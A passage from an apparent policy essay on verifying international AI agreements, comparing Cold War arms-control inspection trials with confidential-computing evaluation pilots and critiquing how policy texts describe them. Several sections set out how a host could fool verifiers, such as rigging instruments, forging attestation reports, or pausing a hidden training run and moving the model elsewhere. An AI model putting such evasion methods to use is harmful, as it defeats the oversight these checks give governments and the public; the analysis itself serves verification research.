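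If the hosts had been honest, the instruments would have given correct results, and the organisers could have reported a successful trial of a laboratory procedure that failed 96% of the time against cheating. Instead, the agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in a laboratory they completely controlled.

Officials disagreed about whether the test had been worthwhile. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an internal memo written after the fieldwork, staff repeated their earlier view that the test would be of "doubtful value" because it would produce few surprises. They pointed out that the government had already decided it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium changed hands. But the agency's final report recommended another full rehearsal before any foreign inspection and concluded that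 "all problems cannot be anticipated". One surprise was that inspectors could deduce the dimensions of a weapon's nuclear core from its unclassified empty container.

No treaty has used the procedure. Later agreements between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, launchers and deployed warheads, but did not have inspectors watch warheads being dismantled. In *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*, Aftergood calls the test "scarcely a footnote" in the history of nuclear weapons.

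### Rehearsals at home

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted each member to be able to request an inspection of any site on another member's territory, including military bases whose secrets had nothing to do with chemical weapons. To find out whether a government could accept this, Britain held six practice inspections at its own sensitive sites. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), who was technical adviser to the British delegation, writes that the early ones went badly. Inspectors who had to argue for access to every room became more suspicious, especially when they finally got into a building and found it empty.

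The British responded with a method they called random selective access. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose any 20% of the bunkers. Staff covered sensitive features in the chosen bunkers before the inspectors went in, and others checked that the staff removed nothing. At a plant that made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and again offered access to 20% of them. The inspectors never saw enough to work out what the building was for.

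Cooper overstates the case in claiming that inspectors' free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes" ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. If inspectors see 8 zones out of 40 and one zone contains something illegal, they have a 20% chance of choosing it. With three such zones the chance rises to about 50%, and with ten to about 92%. The method would therefore probably find a large stockpile spread over many zones but miss a small cache in one. A host could also keep forbidden material at another site, though inspectors could ask to go there too. Cooper describes no trial in which the hosts hid anything for the inspectors to find.

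Other countries ran their own trials. According to the news chronology published with Cooper's article, France began in June 1990 with an ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive", and Canada used a pharmaceutical plant. Records of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating forum, list reports from Yugoslavia and West Germany. A later list from the Conference adds New Zealand and a report on two joint practice inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union tentatively agreed in August 1990 to hold two trial inspections with each other. Greco (1991) wrote in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that the national trials prepared governments for membership and provided information that could improve the convention's text.

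Negotiators completed the draft convention in August 1992, with both routine and challenge inspections, as the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty* (1992) reported. The convention's verification annex lists random selective access among the ways a state may protect a sensitive site. It also lists removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and turning off data displays, all of which appear in Cooper's article. This is the clearest case of a procedure moving from an exercise with a cooperating host into a treaty. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody has yet used the procedure against a state suspected of cheating.

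### Instruments that both sides trust

Inspectors can send a small sample of uranium to their own laboratory, but they could not solve the problem left by Field Test 34 this way, because a warhead's radiation reveals its design. The Atomic Energy Commission found that even a portable Geiger counter revealed extremely sensitive information. Inspectors therefore need an instrument that measures the warhead and reports only whether it passes. The host will worry that the instrument secretly records the design, while the inspectors will worry that the host has rigged it to show a pass.

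Britain and Norway worked on this problem from 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain playing the inspector. A cobalt source stood in for plutonium, just as GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model in the 2024 pilot. They also developed a detector that shows a green or red light and hides the underlying measurement. The two countries were allies, so neither had much reason to sabotage the other's electronics.

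In 2014, the US State Department and a non-profit called the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which extended this work to a larger group of countries. France and Germany organised one of its exercises, in 2019, where inspectors followed a mock warhead through dismantlement at a site in Germany. Russia and China did not take part.

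To build trust in such a detector, the two sides can make several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the others apart. If the host has rigged one copy out of ten, there is only a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it for the measurement. If the host has rigged them all, the inspectors will find out. Aumann and Lindell's protocol relies on the same idea. The host keeps the copy that measured the warhead, so the inspectors don't take its secrets away with them.

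The method works only if inspectors can recognise a rigged copy when they open it. That is plausible for a simple detector with a few old-fashioned chips, but much less plausible for a modern GPU, which has tens of billions of transistors and a signing key that its manufacturer may have copied.

Governments have usually accepted weaker guarantees. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Greco notes, the inspected side could examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival, and only the inspected side could operate measuring devices, which it did at the inspectors' request. This protected the host's secrets but gave the inspectors less assurance that the readings were genuine.

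### Which exercises led to something

The remaining precedents came after their treaty was negotiated. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996. In October 1998, American and Russian specialists held a tabletop exercise at Snezhinsk, home of a Russian weapons laboratory. One aim, according to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, was to find ambiguous treaty provisions. In late 2014, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty held a five-week field exercise in Jordan. Inspectors searched the territory of an invented country for signs of an underground explosion that the organisers had simulated. The treaty has not entered into force, so no one has carried out a real inspection under it.

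| Exercise | Host | A rival of the inspectors? | Did anyone try to cheat? | Main lesson | Used by a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field Test 34, 1967 | US weapons plants | No | Yes, with fakes and rigged laboratories | Inspectors can't rely on the host's instruments | No |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Soviet Academy of Sciences | Yes, though the visitors were private scientists | No | The Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments | Indirectly, as a precedent |
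| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Each superpower in turn | Yes | No | Both sides could measure at the other's site; honest tests can look illegal | Yes, in 1990 |
| Chemical trial inspections, about 1990 | Mostly the inspecting country itself | Mostly no | Not in the British accounts | Random choice protects secrets and calms disputes | Yes, in 1992 |
| UK–Norway exercises, from 2009 | Norway, later Britain | No, allies | Not the main purpose | A simple instrument might hide warhead secrets | No |
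| Jordan field exercise, 2014 | Jordan, as an invented state | No | Simulated violation | Inspectors can practise a full search | The treaty came first and is not in force |
| Disarmament partnership, from 2014 | Partner countries | No | Not by a real opponent | Many countries can agree on procedures | No |

The exercises that contributed to treaties took place during negotiations, and each addressed a specific objection to a draft. For the British trials, it was the fear that inspectors would learn military secrets, and for the joint experiment, it was the American complaint about yields. Each also produced a procedure that diplomats could write down. The host did not have to be a rival, since the British used their own bases, and simulated cheating was not necessary either. The exercise with the most realistic cheating led to no treaty, perhaps partly because its results were so discouraging.

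Cooperative trials seem useful for reaching agreement, but these cases offer little evidence about catching cheats. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with the ratification of the threshold treaty on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American inspectors never used the new procedures on a Soviet explosion. Neither they nor the inspectors under the chemical convention's challenge procedure ever faced a host with something to hide, so we can't tell from the record how well the rehearsed methods would have worked.

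### Was political will the real cause?

A sceptic could say that the exercises did nothing, because governments held trials and signed treaties only when they already wanted an agreement. The threshold treaty offers a lot of support for this view. Presidents Nixon and Ford accepted seismic estimates that were accurate only to within a factor of two, because cheating inside that margin would have brought little military advantage. The Reagan administration, which opposed further limits on testing, treated the same margin as a fatal flaw. Van der Vink and Paine point out that this misrepresented the statistics, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the limit.

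An earlier episode also suggests that politics came first. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet Union agreed a few months later. After the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, the United States withdrew the equipment, although seismology had not changed.

Officials can even use exercises to delay a treaty. CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test in advance and lets foreigners place a cable beside the bomb, so it cannot find secret tests under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that colleagues who opposed a ban regarded these limitations "as virtues", because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a ban. The Reagan administration also refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations near the Nevada site unless they first watched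 a demonstration of CORRTEX.

The seismic stations are the best evidence that a trial can change politics. They went ahead despite the US government's opposition, and the Natural Resources Defense Council reported that several moderate members of Congress saw them as a sign of a new Soviet attitude to verification. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, though Congress dropped the measure that autumn. The Council was describing its own project, so its account needs some caution. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the "Soviet-American project", similarly conclude that non-governmental groups can influence the political climate. By 1993 the private effort had grown into an official research network, with 11 stations operating in the former Soviet Union and seven under construction.

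Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team at the joint experiment in Nevada, thought that personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the monitoring methods. Scientists from both countries trace decades of cooperation between their laboratories to the experiment. But the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the experiment a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The thaw is probably the main reason the two governments were willing to sign. The exercises had more influence on the terms, and the British list of protective measures would have been hard to write without them.

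Seven exercises are too few to separate the two explanations properly. A fair test would compare pairs of governments that had run trials with pairs that were equally keen on an agreement but had not run any, and there are no such cases in the historical record.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Seismic monitoring had an advantage that AI monitoring lacks, because an underground explosion sends waves through the Earth whether or not the host cooperates. A station in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometres away. Missile inspectors could also use physical signals. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors used neutron emissions to tell apart two Soviet missiles with identical first stages, only one of which was illegal. An AI model's weights give no outward sign of what the model will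 do.

Training does leave physical traces, such as power use, but a data centre draws a lot of power when it is doing permitted work too. Seismologists could also combine different types of wave to improve their estimates. If one method is accurate to within a factor K, then Z methods with independent errors are accurate to within

F = K^(1/√Z).

Three methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 give a combined estimate accurate to a factor of about 1.5, provided their errors are independent. An AI verifier could combine power, network and memory checks in the same way, but a clever cheat will try to fool all of them at once, so the errors may not be independent. Seismologists have a similar problem with small explosions, because setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens all of its seismic waves.

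The test-ban record is therefore a poor guide to AI. Chemical weapons are a better comparison, because the same equipment can serve legal industry or an illegal programme, and inspections could expose commercial secrets. War on the Rocks gives an example from biotechnology, where a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Field Test 34 is closer still to the problem of a verifier who relies on the prover's own chips, because its hosts changed what the instruments reported while the inspectors followed every step correctly.

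Even these comparisons make AI treaties look too easy to verify in some respects. Random selective access relies on the host not being able to move a stock of chemical shells after inspectors choose where to look and before they arrive. A data centre operator could pause a hidden training run in seconds and send the partly trained model to another building over a cable, so inspectors would have to freeze or record the network before announcing which machines they wanted to see. Inspectors can also check years later whether a state still has a declared stock of uranium, but they can't confirm that nobody kept a copy of a deleted model.

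Secrets are also harder to protect in AI verification. The inspectors of 1967 took away notes, photographs and one very small sample of radioactive material. An AI monitor could collect years of records. Because a rival could later analyse them with much better tools than exist today, as War on the Rocks warns, a prover can't easily judge what it is giving away.

Unlike warhead inspections, AI inspections can be rehearsed on the real equipment at little risk. Nobody could let a foreign team tamper with a nuclear weapon, and even Field Test 34 used weapons already due for retirement. But researchers can buy the same GPUs that a treaty would cover, hide real training runs on them and invite others to look for them. Exercises in which an opponent tries to cheat were rare and expensive in nuclear arms control, but they should be much cheaper for AI.

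## Do pilots with willing operators build what a treaty would need?

Someone can accept that a smooth trial reveals little about a hostile owner and still want more trials, because they leave behind working software, tried procedures and organisations that have come to expect checks. Britain's practice inspections similarly left a list of protective measures for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Supporters add that private customers already pay for some of the same technology, and that governments could use it at home before relying on it abroad.

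If they are wrong, the main loss is the time of a few specialists. Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by optimistic measures, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

### Software that outlived the first trial

The 2026 evaluations of Gemini reused the basic design of OpenMined's PySyft software from 2024, including its way of coordinating a protected GPU. The first trial ran on an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud and the second on an Intel processor in Google's, so the system doesn't depend on one processor maker or one cloud, although both trials needed an NVIDIA GPU. The first trial used public stand-ins for secrets and showed which features were missing, and the second protected real secrets. We would expect this pattern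 if the stepping-stone argument is right.

OpenMined also reports that years of pilots, with partners including Reddit and the US Census Bureau, exposed practical problems that academic work on privacy technology has largely overlooked. For example, two organisations have to connect without opening new holes in their firewalls and keep working together when one updates its software before the other. Governments would run into the same problems, which are much easier to find with a friendly partner.

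A treaty would make some problems harder than they are between willing operators. Gloria Z argues that once somebody finds and repairs a flaw in a chip's firmware, an auditor should immediately treat machines on the old version as insecure. Two companies can sort out a late update with a phone call, but rival states would have to agree how many days a prover may take to install a repair and what the verifier may conclude from reports signed in the meantime.

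The software also has to handle much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting held that May by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for training or running them at scale. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 such GPUs, with no room left for the calculations. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many linked machines as their next step. Cloud customers want those too, so this gap will probably close without government help.

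Other gaps may remain even if the pilots grow larger. A treaty would need a record of how a developer trained a model from scratch, a comparison between the tested weights and those in public use, and an account of the chips that took no part in the trial. Trask and colleagues include none of these in the next steps they describe. A third pilot of the same kind might therefore come closer to the scale a treaty needs without supplying any of the three.

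### Agreeing on what to run

Trask and colleagues set out a procedure that other organisations could copy. As in 2024, the code doesn't run until both sides have approved it. One party starts the protected machine and pays for it, and the only privilege this gives that party is the power to turn the machine off. The two sides also decide in advance whether one or both will receive the result.

Organisations that have taken part in pilots have already answered questions about hosting, payment and access that diplomats would otherwise face for the first time. This experience is useful even if nobody ever trusts the chips, because any method of checking secret computations needs rules about who can read the code and what information can leave the room.

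Requiring both sides to approve each computation is reasonable in a voluntary evaluation but would not work in a treaty, because a prover with something to hide could refuse the one test that would expose it. Negotiators would need to approve a set of test programs in advance and let the verifier choose when to run them and on which machines. The British hosts did something similar when they agreed that inspectors could pick any 20% of the bunkers.

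Advance approval would also save a great deal of time. In the 2024 pilot, people spent nearly 27 minutes of the call agreeing on one computation. If a verifier made 10,000 checks a day and each one needed such a call, about 560 calls would have to run at once throughout an eight-hour day. If the two sides approved one program and ran it 10,000 times, the same discussion would average less than a fifth of a second per check. Attestation already identifies programs by their fingerprints, so a treaty could list the fingerprints of approved programs in an annex.

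A willing AI company could now sign a list of programs and, for six months, let an outside evaluator run any of them without notice. The trial would show whether the company kept its word when a check interrupted a product launch. Existing pilots could not show this because everyone had agreed on the date in advance.

### Who has taken part

The claim about norms is that companies and governments will come to see checks as normal after going through a few. So far, few have taken part. Anthropic and the UK's AI institute joined a trial in 2024, and Google, Singapore's AI institute, AVERI and MLCommons joined one in 2026. Only OpenMined took part in both. The US government has signed a research agreement with OpenMined but has not yet been an evaluator in a published trial. All three governments are on friendly terms, and both AI companies are American.

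A company shows it has accepted a norm when it submits to a check it would rather avoid, or feels obliged to explain why it refused. Neither has happened yet. Google had a good reason to volunteer, because a safety score is worth more when nobody can suspect the model has seen the questions. Isaac and colleagues give this as the trial's purpose, and hope the trial will help the wider industry. But a company gains much less from proving it stayed under a training limit, unless its competitors have to prove the same.

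There are some signs of a wider change. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's answers so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights. This commitment doesn't depend on any one evaluator asking for it.

Pilots could also establish the wrong norm. In the Gemini trial, the developer ran the machine, and the developer's own services signed and checked the report. Evaluators who get used to this may find it hard to insist on an independent arrangement later, especially if companies can point to years of successful tests.

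No Chinese company or institution took part in either trial, but Chinese customers can rent the same kind of technology. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, a manual updated in March 2026, explains how to rent a machine in Beijing that combines Intel's protected virtual machines with one or eight NVIDIA GPUs. The customer can compare the GPU's signed measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

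The check in the manual's example also depends on Alibaba. The customer installs the checking software from an Alibaba address. The software then queries an Alibaba service to see whether any certificate has been revoked, and the sample output shows that this step omits the random number that would prove the answer is fresh. This would hardly matter to a Chinese firm renting a server, but a foreign verifier would be relying on Alibaba as AVERI relied on Google, and would want to bring its own software.

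A pilot on such a machine, with a Chinese model and a foreign evaluator, would provide new evidence on whether a Chinese institution would rely on reports signed by Intel and NVIDIA, whether a Western evaluator would accept a Chinese host, and whether both governments would allow it. Because the host would be willing, the pilot still wouldn't measure resistance to cheating, but the disagreements it caused would be much closer to those in a real negotiation.

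Fist and colleagues suggest that an international network of government AI institutes work with China's institute on verification techniques. The network has ten members, including the United Kingdom, Singapore and the United States, but not China. They also point out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing in third countries, so a data centre in one of those countries might be an easier place to begin.

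### What private customers already buy

Gloria Z's essay makes the most developed case for building on commercial products. In the private AI services she describes, software on the user's device checks an attestation report from the company's machine before sending anything. The company could let a treaty auditor check reports from all of its machines in almost the same way, to see which software they were running without reading anybody's messages.

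Governments could then add rules to the attested software. For example, it might have to pass each request through a safety filter, or regularly add a summary of the computing it had used to a log that nobody can secretly alter. Governments would be adding these checks to systems that some of the world's richest companies had already built for their own reasons, so they wouldn't need to persuade those companies to adopt burdensome new procedures. Gloria Z also hopes this would protect personal privacy, since she regards mass surveillance in the name of safety as one of the worst ways AI governance could fail.

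The argument depends on how much customers' needs overlap with a treaty's requirements. The middle column of this table is a rough judgement based on her description of the two problems.

| What someone has to establish | Would buyers of private AI pay for it? | Would a treaty need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The expected program started on a genuine chip | Yes | Yes |
| The program keeps users' messages private | Yes | Yes, or checking becomes surveillance |
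| The model is the one that passed a test | Some would | Yes, if the treaty limits companies to tested models |
| An owner with physical access can't forge the report | Few would | Yes |
| A government can't make the chip vendor forge it | Few would | Yes |
| The other chips in the building did nothing forbidden | No | Yes |

Customers pay for the substantial work in the table's first rows, including protected GPUs, attestation software and methods for publishing code that outsiders can check. Governments would otherwise have to fund it. Commercial demand also pushes companies to solve problems such as running a large model across many protected chips.

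The evidence of demand is too thin to support the argument. Gloria Z infers demand from the number of companies that offer such services, and gives no sales figures. WhatsApp's private AI system shows that its owner expects privacy to be worth the expense, but WhatsApp is free to its users, so the system doesn't show that customers will pay for attestation. AI developers may be more reliable customers. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that they have their own reason to prove which model is running, because an employee or intruder might tamper with it. This use is closer to what a rule about tested models would require, but a developer guarding against its own staff will naturally keep the keys, whereas a treaty would have to guard against the developer itself.

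In their Institute for Progress report, Fist and colleagues write that most promising verification technologies do not yet exist as working prototypes and are too far from commercialisation for industry to develop on its own. This is compatible with the commercial argument because the two concern different technologies in the table. Gloria Z writes mainly about confidential computing, which companies already sell. The report also covers devices that infer a data centre's activity from its power use, automatic reruns of sampled work, and AI systems that inspect secret records and then have their memory wiped. Hardly anyone would buy these without an agreement to enforce.

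Commercial use may also lead to carelessness. Gloria Z warns that friction makes people neglect updates and replace real checks with empty ones, and writes that she would look there first if she were the adversary. A private AI service can run for years with a check that silently accepts everything, because no customer has a reason to send it a bad report. A treaty body that inherited the software would have to test it with forged reports and outdated versions before relying on it.

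### Easier cases at home

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026), lead author of *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposes starting with work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, because confidential computing is probably good enough for that. He writes that developers now generally let outside evaluators send a model questions and read its answers. With confidential computing, they could also safely let evaluators examine weights or training data. Customers could learn exactly which model they were using, and a company could use one system to demonstrate compliance with several sets of rules.

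Harack does not extend this to state secrets. He thinks it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break current confidential computing. For the most sensitive cases, he describes a different system. The prover's hardware uses a method the verifier finds credible to produce cryptographic commitments, which fix the data without revealing it. Later, the prover brings the original data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The commitments show whether the data is the same, and the verifier's tests run there without either side seeing the other's secrets. He expects a more complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

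Early domestic use would therefore help only partly in building the system Harack wants for rival states. Lessons about reviewing code, protecting test questions and limiting what leaves the room would still apply, but confidence in a commercial chip's signature would be much less useful, because the shared data centre is meant partly to avoid relying on that signature.

Governments may not need the technology for domestic rules. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action may make domestic enforcement feasible today. A regulator can demand documents and take a company to court, which no verifier can do to a foreign state. Domestic use could therefore succeed for years with a fairly weak technical check, because the courts compensate for its weakness.

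Agreements between competing companies would be better practice for a treaty than pilots with willing operators. The Institute for Progress report mentions security measures that are too costly for one company to adopt alone but worthwhile if every company adopts them, such as excluding data on making viruses more dangerous from training. Each company would have a motive to break such an agreement secretly and a reason to fear being caught. That would make it a covert adversary in Aumann and Lindell's sense, though a much less capable one than a state. None of the existing pilots involved competitors checking each other.

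### Should the effort go to other designs?

Critics of this path argue that rival states will never both trust the same commercial chip, so specialists should work on systems that don't require that trust. Cankaya's working paper on low-trust verification takes this view. Each side would rely only on its own hardware, and the two sides would check each other.

1. An optical splitter copies the light in the cables that connect a group of AI machines to the outside. It contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it.
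2. A network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a data centre's cables, turns the copy into hashes. The tap belongs to the verifier, but the prover watches its output to make sure that only hashes leave the building.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data inside a guarded room.
4. Each side examines the data and reruns the work on machines it trusts. The verifier receives only a short, agreed result, after both sets of machines have produced the same one.

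The design has two advantages over better chips. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, whereas a new chip takes years to design and would not help with the millions already installed. It also avoids the need to prove that a processor with billions of transistors contains no hidden flaw. *AViD Workshop 2026* supports part of this case, concluding that reports generated by trusted hardware inside an adversary's data centre would probably not be enough on their own against a state, and that measuring activity from outside would probably resist some kinds of manipulation better.

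But the scheme creates other difficulties. Guards have to protect the taps and the room around the clock. The prover's records must be detailed enough for a rerun to match exactly, and engineers must stop machines from sending data out by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines. The scheme is no better than attestation at finding a hidden data centre. The full system also exists only on paper, while two organisations can run a TEE pilot this year.

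The usual reply is that funders can support both these pilots and work aimed directly at treaty verification. Fist and colleagues argue for "multiple parallel bets" because the need is urgent, and note that verification could combine several methods and check whether their results agree. Much of the work in the pilots is also done by people who would not otherwise work on treaties. For example, Google probably would not have assigned the staff who worked on the Gemini evaluations to build network taps instead.

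The reply is less convincing about the specialists. If there are only about 50, a project that needs ten takes up a fifth of the field. A pilot that repeats an earlier one with a slightly larger model is probably a poor use of their time, particularly when AI companies and evaluators have their own reasons to pay for it. They could contribute much more by working on a pilot that tested something a treaty would need, such as unannounced checks or a host from a rival country.

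Much of the pilots' software would also be useful in the low-trust design. The guarded room needs a way for both sides to approve code, hide test questions and control the output, whichever chips it uses. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about attestation and about whether to spend money making TEEs resist attack by a state. That spending is hardest to justify if rival governments would reject the vendor's signature however well the chip withstands attack.

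### What funders are paying for

Private funders are supporting both approaches. OpenMined says a multi-year commitment from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, carried its work from early prototypes to the Gemini evaluations. In 2026 Coefficient Giving also ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations working on AI verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists the incubator alongside quick research grants from the workshop's organisers, who had invited speakers on confidential computing, power sensors and zero-knowledge proofs (mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly, without revealing its contents). The Institute for Progress offered $10,000 for winning project proposals, along with help finding a team and further money.

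Fist and colleagues want the US government to do much more. Their main proposal is a consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that would set goals, award grants and coordinate several projects:

- Shared hardware on which researchers could test verification tools and try to break them. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for this work might cost tens of millions.
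- Prizes for well-defined problems, and a larger contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements.
- A pilot data centre that combines the separate tools and runs advanced AI workloads at a reasonable cost.

Outside the consortium, Fist and colleagues want DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. They also ask intelligence agencies to look for large undeclared data centres abroad, which none of the other projects would find. These priorities fit the table above fairly well, because most of the money would go to things that private customers don't buy. The list still includes stronger versions of NVIDIA's confidential computing, so they have not given up on trusted chips.

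Fist and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that foreign governments may have less confidence in technology from an American-led programme, because Washington helped to develop it. Ideally, several governments would take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but Fist and colleagues think that starting quickly probably matters more.

Their reasoning is sound for equipment that each country can build for itself, like a tap or a machine for rerunning work, but riskier for a chip whose signature both sides must accept. They also recommend using the American dialogue with China on AI, planned for September 2026 when they wrote, to discuss which verification technologies the two countries would use and whether they would check each other directly or through a third party. If Chinese officials said then that they would not accept reports signed by American chip makers, the consortium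 would know before it had built a data centre that relied on those reports.

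## Have policy analyses claimed more than the demonstrations showed?

People who want governments to pay for verification, or to negotiate as if it were possible, have often cited OpenMined's projects as an example that already works. Several policy texts overstate what happened in those projects. Few conclude, even from an accurate account of a trial, that the tool would catch a hostile state, and most warn against that conclusion.

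### The 2024 pilot in Lawfare

In April 2026, Harack published an article on AI verification in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security. He begins with the general idea that one party can run a program on its private data and show another party only the result, and the second party "can be certain that the correct code was run against the correct data". The United States and China could therefore check each other's compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets.

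He then claims that privacy-preserving verification "is already possible for AI", citing the 2024 pilot as evidence. He writes that OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic showed how they could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from more than one organisation. He adds that their approach "could be applied at scale today".

The pilot used GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset in place of real secrets. Harack's wording is partly defensible, because the partners did show how the procedure would work and the software handled both assets as if they were secret. But most readers would conclude that an AI company and a government had trusted the machine with material they cared about. That is the most persuasive part of the story, and it did not happen until the Gemini evaluations, four months after his article.

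The pilot's own summary may have contributed to the mistake. In it, Trask and colleagues write that Anthropic provided an open-source model as a proxy for its own models, but they describe the other half of the test only as a dataset hosted by the institute. They explain later, in the description of the experiment, that this dataset was also a stand-in and had only five rows. Someone who read only the summary could easily suppose that the institute's dataset was real.

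The claim about scale has less support. Trask and colleagues write that the pilot's purpose "was not to demonstrate scale". They leave to future work problems such as how clusters of protected GPUs would schedule large jobs, how the parties would track progress, and how they would divide the cost. Each computation in the pilot needed half an hour of discussion, and they also want research into avoiding this. A month after Harack's article, the participants at the AViD workshop judged that current confidential computing was typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale.

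Harack may have meant that many organisations could each run a modest evaluation, not that anybody could run a very large one. The paragraph around his claim discusses AI companies and safety institutes, which are willing participants. The claim is plausible on that reading, but the evidence for it is that cloud providers sell the hardware, and a trial with five rows of data adds almost nothing to that.

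The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group Harack is affiliated with, makes the same point more carefully. It says that low-sensitivity computations can be checked privately today "at a limited scale", using the same NVIDIA chips Harack names, but that highly sensitive work will need serious investment in data-centre security. An official deciding whether to fund research or start drafting treaty language could reasonably choose differently after reading "at a limited scale" rather than "at scale".

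Harack's claim about the "correct data" is the most important of these for a treaty, but the pilot did not test it. Although both organisations approved the program, the procedure did not compare the model on the protected machine with any model in use elsewhere, so a dishonest company could have supplied a better-behaved model. Harack's proposal for sensitive cases adds this comparison through cryptographic commitments, which suggests he doesn't think the pilot's approach is enough for rival states.

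He also suggests that developers could use confidential computing to demonstrate that their models will not lie to customers and regulators in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Protected hardware can show that a particular test ran and what the score was, but whether a good score means that a model won't lie depends on the test. Scher and Thiergart write more generally that the science of AI evaluations is at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems.

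Harack clearly warns against betting on current confidential computing to withstand a great power, and this warning applies directly to the step from a friendly pilot to a treaty between rivals. But it comes five paragraphs after his account of the pilot. Someone who reads the whole article will get an exaggerated idea of what happened in 2024 but a sound idea of how far to trust the technology. A reader who stops early, or sees only an extract in a briefing, will read about an American-Chinese treaty and then a successful pilot without reaching the warning.

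### What other writers cite

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the working paper by Baker and colleagues, mentions the same pilot more briefly, saying that the UK institute tried out confidential evaluations with Anthropic. The word "confidential" overstates what the pilot did, since it used public stand-ins, but the claim that somebody had piloted the method is true. The paper also cites AICert, Mithril Security's open-source certificate tool.

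Neither citation matters much to the argument, because Baker and colleagues are blunt about the technology's weaknesses. They write that many of the tools they discuss "have yet to be built or stress-tested". In their summary, they list "severe security challenges", such as untrusted suppliers, as a main disadvantage of security features in AI chips, and add that governments may have to replace insecure chips. They also note that their paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

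The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reports rely less on demonstrations. Scher and Thiergart cite none in their executive summary. They predict that minimal versions of confidential testing will probably be available soon, but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. A year later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous AI development. They believe it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. This claim is far bolder than any Harack bases on the pilot, but it depends on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. They cite no trial in their abstract, where they also warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

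Harack's Lawfare article builds on a longer Oxford report he wrote with colleagues. Summarizing the report's first steps, he distinguishes what existing technology can already support from a more complete system, which he expects to take a few more years of work.

*AViD Workshop 2026* cites a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, who described how auditors could test a model without either side handing over its secrets. The summary presents this as an example of how technical progress allows closer cooperation between AI developers and outsiders, and OpenMined's projects support that claim well. The summary also mentions that an auditor's tests might contain classified data, but none of the published demonstrations used classified data, and Harack advises against assuming that confidential computing can protect state secrets.

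*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, is a useful comparison because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. Its abstract divides the methods into three groups, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The abstract describes the methods as varying in maturity and cites no demonstration. Shih, Song and colleagues think that any practical arrangement acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities.

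The least careful claim about this technology appears in RAND's guide to securing AI systems. Near the top of the page on confidential computing, RAND repeats a statement by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets for customers, that protected areas of a processor are tamper-proof against physical access, citing the company's homepage. RAND describes the AICert demonstration responsibly on the same page, listing it among "commercial off-the-shelf solutions" but including the warning, already mentioned, against using it in production.

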